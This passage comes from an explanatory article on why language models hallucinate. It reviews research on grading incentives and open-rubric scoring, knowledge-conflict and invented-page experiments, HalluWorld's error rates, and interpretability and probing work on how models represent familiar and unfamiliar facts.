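which is positive only if q is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. At 75% the gain and loss cancel out, and at 60% the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint.)

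A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience's net score deducts one point for each error, which corresponds to t = 0.5.

Some school and university entrance exams have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how AI evaluators apply them. First, the prompt should state the penalty, which makes the test "open rubric". The right penalty depends on the use, since getting an elevator's capacity wrong can do more harm than expanding an acronym incorrectly. A single model can adjust to each stated penalty and do well under all of them, but if the penalty is unstated, a model suited to one will do badly under another.

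They also propose adding these rubrics to the main benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests. A model that abstains more might score higher on one hallucination test but lower on many tests of accuracy.

### The experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers the same question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the program returns the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The researchers ran four models on all the SimpleQA questions, with and without this method. In the table, each pair of figures gives the result without the method and then with it:

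| Model | Right, no rubric stated | Wrong, no rubric stated | Score, no penalty (stated) | Score, penalty of 1 (stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

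The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

Without a stated rubric, the method removed far more wrong answers than right ones. Of the questions GPT-5 answered, the share it got right rose from about 53% to 75%. But accuracy over all questions fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With the rubrics stated, the method raised every score.

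Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so for the no-penalty column the researchers replaced the abstention method with one in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points in that column show that choosing between two attempts helps a little, but not that an abstention method can outperform on accuracy.

The method raised all four scores even when the researchers deducted a point per error without telling the models, for example from 0.05 to 0.28 for GPT-5. Stating the penalty also helped without the method, because the models could adjust to it. When the prompt included the rubric, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

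The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the method, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the prompt had made clear that answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

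The experiment did not train any models. It shows which scores would favor an existing method, but no one has yet tested whether models would hallucinate less if developers trained them against such scores.

### How well the premises hold

The theorem applies to any model, but it guarantees errors only if δ is small. Pretraining gives a reason to expect a small δ, but later training can make it large. The theorem therefore explains where guessing comes from, but it can't predict a finished chatbot's hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and they expect a well-trained chatbot to be poorly calibrated in this sense because it should abstain more often than the writers of its training texts did. They also report that a follow-up experiment by Miao and Kearns largely confirms the predicted link between hallucinations, calibration and facts seen once.

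The rule about facts seen once also requires the facts to be arbitrary, with no pattern that would help a model guess. Birthdays meet this condition better than birthplaces, since a musician with a Scottish name and a Scottish record label was probably born in Scotland. A model that learns such patterns will guess right more often than the rule predicts. The formula also becomes useless when there are few possible wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the lower limit is never above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions.

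The grading argument proves that guessing raises accuracy scores, but not that developers choose models mainly by those scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and was less accurate than o4-mini. Some current models abstain on nearly every question they can't answer, while others rarely do, even though their developers all have access to the same benchmarks. Developers can evidently resist the incentive to favor models that guess. Kalai and colleagues declare that three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming hallucination partly on how others score its models.

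They also acknowledge limits to open-rubric tests. Users rarely state how confident a model should be before it answers, so a test with no stated rubric is closer to ordinary use. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out hedged answers, partial answers and requests for clarification. A biography with one false detail would be marked wrong as a whole, though counting its errors would be more natural. Some mistakes depend on information outside the prompt, as when a user asks about "phones" but means landlines.

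### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers have argued that language models will always hallucinate. The best-known proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* by Xu and co-authors, who use the very broad definition described earlier.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could use a calculator and a database of questions and answers to answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and output "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are compatible because they use different definitions. Xu and co-authors count this system's abstentions as failures, while Kalai and colleagues count them as valid responses. Xu and co-authors prove that every model fails on some input, possibly one that nobody ever enters, while Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a particular kind of model makes errors.

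The "must" in the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to calibrated models. Kalai and Vempala state that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, since later training can reduce it while making the model less calibrated.

Avoiding every error may still make a model much less useful. The calculator and database, for example, would be a poor replacement for a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis, Kleinberg and others showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Even a model that followed an open rubric perfectly would make mistakes. With t = 0.75, it should answer when it is 80% confident, and one in five of those answers would be wrong. Removing nearly all errors would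 require a threshold close to 100%, and the model would then withhold many correct answers.

OpenAI adds that a small model may recognise its limits more easily than a large one. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in the language, while one with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence for each answer.

None of these results shows that a model must be unfaithful to a document in its prompt. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason for such errors, because a program that could check outputs against the document could discard the unfaithful ones. Such checking is difficult in practice, and the judges in FACTS Grounding missed many unfaithful responses. But the prompt does contain the fact needed to correct the error, whereas checking could not recover Orrock's birthday from data that never contained it.

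## Whether models track their sources

The statistical argument explains errors about facts that a model never learned. A broader argument is that training only teaches language models to write plausible text, so they do not track any source, even a document in the prompt, and a summary that is faithful to its document is faithful by luck.

### The plausible-continuation argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

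1. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that people wrote, not for agreeing with a source.
2. A model's outputs therefore follow plausibility.
3. Plausible text matches the source only by coincidence.
4. So models do not track their sources.

Three critiques of language models come close to this, but each defends a different claim.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange telegraph messages, and a very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It learns to predict one islander's replies so well that it can cut the cable and take that person's place. The octopus handles small talk well, but when the other islander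 is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no useful advice, because it has never connected the words with actual sticks or bears.

Bender and Koller's argument is about the link between language and things outside it, whereas a summary has to agree with another text. They accept that a system might translate accurately without understanding either language, and an accurate translation depends on its source in the way that tracking requires. They also exempt systems trained on tasks such as reading comprehension, because the data for those tasks specifies how one text relates to another. A chatbot fine-tuned on documents and answers about them seems to fall under this exemption.

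Bender and Koller's claim about meaning is still disputed. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay written in response, calls it a subject of "interest, debate, and sometimes outright confusion". One objection is that public code includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the expected outputs, so a model could learn from text alone what the code does. Bender and Koller accept this for a model equipped to interpret such tests, but call it partial grounding. GPT-2 answered their bear question with "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, but that does not settle what they understand, partly because developers now also train them on images and on the results of running code.

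In 2021, Bender, Gebru and co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches together word sequences from its training data based on how words combine, without reference to what they mean. This is close to the premise that outputs follow plausibility. The description covers how a model produces text but does not settle whether the text would change if a document in the prompt changed.

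The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater come closest to the full argument in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, where they write that ChatGPT's effort to sound good "is never directly tied to the world". In their view, connecting a model to a database makes its text more convincing, but the model is still not trying to convey what the database contains. They accept that such a system can be right more often than chance, because true sentences are often likely ones.

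Sarah Fisher replied in 2024 that models can bullshit, by answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but need not do so if developers add suitable guardrails. A simpler reply is that a model can be indifferent to the truth and still track its sources. A thermometer has no concern for the truth, but its reading changes with the temperature. Even if Hicks and his co-authors are right about a model's intentions, or its lack of them, a user would still not know whether a summary depends on the document.

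### When using the source is the best prediction

Language models are trained to predict the next word, and a source earlier in the text is often the best available evidence about that word. This alone does not show that trained models track their sources.

Suppose the training data contains many records of musicians, each followed by a sentence that gives the year of birth. There are 40 possible years, all equally common. A model that ignores the record gives each year a probability of 1/40, so its average loss on that word is ln 40, or 3.69. Now suppose the sentence repeats the year in the record 95% of the time, and otherwise gives one of the other 39 years at random. A model that gives the recorded year a probability of 95% has an average loss of

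−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln(0.05/39) = 0.38

Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards using the record, although the loss never mentions agreement with a source.

The same calculation shows that pretraining rewards tracking only as far as the training texts track what came before them. If the sentences repeat the recorded year only 30% of the time, the lowest possible loss is 3.18, and the model that achieves it gives some other year 70% of the time. This is why training on references that diverge from their sources does harm, and why ClimateGPT used its passages more after Thulke and colleagues removed training answers that did not follow the passages given with them.

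Later training can also reward agreement with a source directly, if developers score answers against the supplied document. Determining whether a given model tracks its sources therefore requires experiments.

### Editing the source

An output tracks a source if a change to the source's content would have changed the output appropriately. An experimenter can test this by changing one fact in the source, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and running the model again. For example, if the experimenter changes Nell Orrock's birthplace in the source from Leith to Dundee, the biography the model writes from it should give Dundee as her birthplace.

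*That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of programming tasks, sets out the comparison formally. Let q be a question and M(q) the model's answer to the question alone, which is its parametric knowledge. The experimenter adds a context c′ that contradicts this answer and records the new response, M(c′, q). The new response can match the context, the earlier answer or neither. This classifies responses by where their information seems to come from, not by whether they are correct.

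Swapping one name is the easiest version of the test. The word "appropriately" asks for more:

- Statements that depend on the edited fact should change too. Orrock was born in 1931, so if the date of her first album moves from 1958 to 1949, a sentence that gives her age at the time should change from 27 to 18.
- Statements that do not depend on the fact should stay the same.
- If the experimenter deletes her birthplace, the output should leave it out or state that the record does not give it.

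A changed answer can also be an accident of sampling, so the experimenter should use greedy decoding or repeat each version several times.

Tracking differs from both truth and faithfulness. Output A in the earlier example tracks the record when it repeats the wrong album date, even though the output is false. A summary of an article about a celebrity may be faithful only because the model has memorised the same facts. Citations added after an answer is written have the same problem. FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard compare outputs with unedited documents, so a high score on either does not by itself show that a model tracks its sources.

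### Documents that contradict memory

Experiments of this kind are called knowledge-conflict experiments, and early ones seemed to give inconsistent results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares a 2021 study, in which models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time, with a 2024 study, in which they followed the contradicting passage about 96% of the time. The 2021 study replaced a name in an existing passage, whose other details still fitted the original person. The 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to this difference. That explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different models, and the paper's own experiments do not vary the quality of the passage.

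The new experiments used 450 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about facts such as who directed a film. Jeripity Venkata split them into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, a program wrote one confident false sentence, such as a statement naming the wrong director. Five models then received the sentence in several settings:

| Model | Followed the sentence, shown alone | After first answering: obscure facts | After first answering: well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
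|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

In the first column, four of the five models repeated the false answer at least 96% of the time, even though the sentences were often implausible. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that outputs match a source only by coincidence.

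In the middle columns, the model had already answered the question when it was told in a new message that a source contradicted its answer. Models kept their answers more often for well-known facts than for obscure ones. Claude's odds of switching fell by about 60% with a tenfold increase in page views. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its results show that this is the rate for obscure ones.) Part of the pattern may come from gaps in the models' knowledge. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the answers they gave up were wrong. DeepSeek also gave neither answer in about a quarter of cases, which lowers its rate without showing that it relied on memory.

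The instruction about which source to use mattered most. In a smaller test of 100 questions, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When it told them to use their own knowledge, with the same sentence still visible, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it 6% to 12% of the time. DeepSeek and Llama switched much less reliably. A model that could only continue text plausibly, without regard to which source the user wanted, would not switch as the first three did.

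A model may also be right to resist the document, since a user who pastes a false claim about a famous film into a chat may want a correction. The prompts in the middle columns did not specify which source the model should follow, so those rates measure the model's default preference rather than what it is able to do.

Researchers disagree about which facts most resist being overridden by context. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the best predictor of resistance is how changeable or disputed a fact is, and popularity is a weaker one. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered but that the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry, a rough measure of changeability, did not. The data probably explains the difference, because PopQA mostly covers stable facts, such as a book's author, and edits to an author's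 entry rarely mean that the authorship changed.

Models can also respond to text they should ignore. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study in which adding an irrelevant passage made six models abandon their original answer in more than 60% of cases. A passage about medieval poetry, for example, should not change a model's answer about who directed *The Dark Knight*. This is also a tracking failure, but here the model depends too much on the prompt rather than too little.

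### Whole pages with the facts replaced

A one-sentence document only tests whether a model copies a name. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) used the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, with 12 questions about each. They made ten new versions of every page by replacing the names, numbers and dates with invented ones. Hand-written rules kept each version coherent. For example, events stayed in order, and the numbers of dead and injured still added up to the total casualties. Some questions asked for a fact stated on the page, and others required arithmetic, reasoning about dates or another inference.

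Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.7% of the questions correctly with the real pages and 92.3% with the invented ones. The scores of the other eight models, all open-weight, fell by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. The high score on invented pages is good evidence of tracking, since no model could have memorised the answers. The drop, which for Claude meant an error rate of 7.7% instead of 4.3%, shows that memory was helping as well.

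If models were ignoring the page and recalling a stored answer, their mistakes on the invented pages should often have matched the real-world facts. Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of mistakes on the reasoning questions did. This is weaker evidence against recall than it looks, because the invented pages no longer contain the names that would normally prompt a model to recall the Apollo program.

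To address this, a second experiment replaced only some of the details. For the three models shown in the main results, including Claude, accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. A half-edited page contradicts what the model learned because it gives familiar people new dates and places, while a fully invented page contradicts little of what the model learned.

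The drop was also concentrated in questions whose answers differed between the real and invented pages. All nine models did significantly worse on reasoning questions of this kind, by 6.5 to 8.1 points, but only three did significantly worse when the correct answer was the same for both pages. If unfamiliar names only made a page harder to process, scores on both kinds of question should have fallen about equally, unless the questions with unchanged answers were easier to begin with.

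The gap between scores on real and invented pages was slightly larger when the model reasoned before answering. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored about 15 points higher than the ordinary version on real pages and 13 points higher on invented ones.

### Reasoning against a familiar association

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) argues that many errors happen when a common association outweighs the detail that should decide the answer. In one example, a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

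Their theory can be written in terms of odds:

odds of the shortcut answer = (how much more common the shortcut is in training) × (how strongly the prompt favors it)

Suppose the shortcut is 20 times as common as the correct answer. If the prompt favors the correct answer by 10 to 1, the shortcut is still twice as likely. If the prompt favors the correct answer by 1,000 to 1, it is 50 times as likely as the shortcut. The main theorem assumes the prompt has no effect on these odds, so frequency alone determines them. It therefore cannot show that models ignore the decisive detail, only what would follow if they did. Hu and colleagues say they made the assumption to keep the mathematics tractable, and they give a second result in which the prompt has a limited effect.

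They tested the idea with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein until it adds that the person did not formulate special relativity. The models could not search the web.

| Model | Errors with names only | Errors with both profiles in the prompt |
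|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% |

Gemini helped to write the questions, so comparing its low error rate with other models' may be unfair. The contrast between the two columns does not depend on that comparison. When the prompt included the relevant facts, models almost never answered with the familiar association instead.

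Missing knowledge explains only some of the errors in the first column. The researchers also asked about the decisive fact for each scientist separately. Depending on the model and setting, 36% to 80% of the errors came on comparisons where the model had answered both of these questions correctly. It had answered both wrongly in at most 5.5% of errors. The models could usually recall at least one of the facts when asked about it alone, but did not always use the facts they could recall when comparing two people. Fame does not explain the errors, since every model made fewer of them when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

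In a second set of 500 questions, the decisive detail was in the prompt itself, as in the car wash example. In one, the payroll department scans receipts while a toll agency needs the original for a refund, and the user asks which version to give payroll. The correct answer is a copy, but a model chose the original. Claude got 16.2% of these questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Gemini 3.6% and DeepSeek 36.4%. These errors are failures to use information in the prompt, but the questions were designed as traps, so the rates do not predict how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

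### Memory and prediction in HalluWorld

Documents are static, but an AI agent also has to keep up with a situation that changes. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, put their earlier definition of hallucination into practice by building small worlds in which a program always knows the true state. One is a grid of rooms with doors, fires and floods, one is a chess game, and one is a record of commands typed into a Linux computer. The models answer questions about what they can currently see, what they saw earlier, what an action would cause, and what nobody could determine from the evidence. These are GPT-5.5's error rates with reasoning on:

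| Type of question | Grid | Chess | Linux terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | 0.4% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Memory of earlier observations | 5.9% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Consequences of an action | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Correct answer is "cannot determine" | 0.1% | not tested | 23.1% |

This model rarely makes errors on questions about what it directly observes. It makes somewhat more errors on memory questions in two of the three worlds. It made none in chess, but that result comes from only about 48 questions, so the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The model has more trouble predicting how a fire or flood will spread and abstaining when the terminal record does not contain the answer.

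The pattern is less clear in other models. Claude Opus 4.6, also with reasoning on, got 22.7% of the direct questions about chess wrong. These questions ask, for example, whether one piece can capture another, so answering them takes some calculation as well as reading the board. GPT-5.5 itself, with reasoning off, got 47.3% of them wrong, along with 85.4% of the chess memory questions. In the grid, reasoning made Claude slightly better at direct observation but worse at predicting consequences. Opus 4.6's error rate on questions about consequences rose from 20.1% to 25.2%.

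Some of the errors come from tracking the wrong source. The grid includes signs and notice boards, a few of which contradict what the model can observe, and Liu and colleagues found that models often repeated the written text. In one level, objects drift down a river, and models tended to give the positions on an old notice instead of working out where the objects had since moved. In the chess test, GPT-5.5's overall error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% when the researchers added a line of text describing the board with two pieces swapped, although the correct board was still in the prompt.

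Even an accurate notice board can increase errors. In one level, Opus 4.6 made errors 42.0% of the time with an accurate notice and 28.4% of the time without it. These errors are evidence against perfect tracking, but also against the view that the model ignores its input. The text in the prompt influenced the outputs, sometimes at the expense of better evidence in the same prompt.

### What happens inside the model

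A model's behavior shows whether its output changes when the source changes. Looking inside the model can show why, and whether it represents the difference between familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. They studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group of features makes the model decline, and it was active by default. When the prompt named someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppressed this group and the model answered. For "Michael Batkin", an invented name, the group stayed active and the model declined. When the researchers turned on the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

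The circuit responds to whether a name is familiar, not to whether the model can recall the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. A plausible explanation is that his name switched off the model's default of declining to answer, even though it could not recall a suitable title. Anthropic traced only a few prompts in one model, so the finding shows how some hallucinations happen, but not how many happen this way.

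Ferrando and co-authors found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models, using films, songs, cities and sports players. Some features were active for entities the model could describe, and others for entities it could not. Strengthening these features could make the model decline questions about a familiar entity or invent details about an unknown one. The researchers found the features in the model before chat training, but the same features also affected refusals in the chat version. Pretraining had apparently already produced a signal of familiarity, which chat training then connected to refusals.

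Parametric knowledge can also contain two competing answers. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines questions for which a model gives an outdated answer even though its weights contain the newer fact, which it can produce when given a time cue. The researchers used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. Copying the state at a single layer from a run with the time cue into a run without it changed the outdated answer in 72% to 85% of cases.

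Adjusting a single attention head is not a dependable way to make a model follow a source in the prompt rather than its memory. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Earlier work described some as "memory heads" and others as "context heads", but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that a head can change roles when the degree of conflict between memory and the prompt changes slightly.

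### Can a model's internal state reveal its errors?

A truth probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported average accuracies of 71% to 83%, depending on the model, on subjects the probe had not been trained on. This suggested that the models' internal activity contains a signal of truth that their output might not reflect.

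Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes, when trained on ordinary statements, did badly on the negations of those statements. A probe that worked for "Paris is in France" might fail for "Paris is not in France". It may have learned something that correlates with truth in the training examples, such as how common a statement is. Training on statements together with their negations can help, but a probe that works on one set of questions still needs testing on others.

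Hu and colleagues' scientist questions are a hard recent test for hallucination detectors. The study measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For answers by Llama 3.1 8B, three detectors based on internal activity scored between 0.57 and 0.66, and three based on uncertainty or disagreement between answers scored between 0.53 and 0.58. A program that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.99. This shows how much easier detection becomes with a source to check against. It does not show that the program is a better detector, because it had far more information than the others.

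The internal detectors did slightly better than the external ones here, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that internal signals are more informative about confabulations. In both cases, the internal signals still fall far short of identifying every error.

Models can also estimate their own knowledge. In 2022, Kadavath and co-authors at Anthropic trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they could answer it. The predictions were useful on familiar kinds of question but poorly calibrated on new ones. The models also gave higher estimates when the researchers added relevant source material to the prompt, as expected if the estimates depend partly on the prompt's contents.

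### Which premises hold

The claim that training rewards probable text fully describes only pretraining. In later training, developers also reward correct answers, refusals and, in some cases, agreement with a document.

Whether outputs follow plausibility depends on what "plausible" means. A model assigns probabilities given the whole prompt. If the prompt includes a record that gives Dundee as Orrock's birthplace, "Dundee" is the plausible continuation, even if "Leith" would be more likely without the record. In this sense outputs do follow plausibility, but that is no reason to expect them to differ from the source.

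The premise that plausible text matches the source only by coincidence depends on the other sense of "plausible", which is typical of the training data whatever the prompt contains. In that sense, the premise is nearly true for facts that appear in neither the prompt nor the weights, because a model can only guess them. The lower bound on errors applies to these facts. The premise is false when the source is a short, clear document. Four models repeated an arbitrary false sentence at least 96% of the time, and Claude answered 92.3% of questions about invented pages correctly, which coincidence cannot explain.

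Models can therefore track their sources, but they do so less reliably when a document contradicts a well-known fact, when a familiar association competes with a detail in the prompt, or when two parts of the prompt contradict each other. They also do so less reliably when the source doesn't contain the answer. GPT-5.5 misread what was on the screen in 0.9% of HalluWorld's terminal questions, but gave a definite answer to 23.1% of those that could not be answered from the record.
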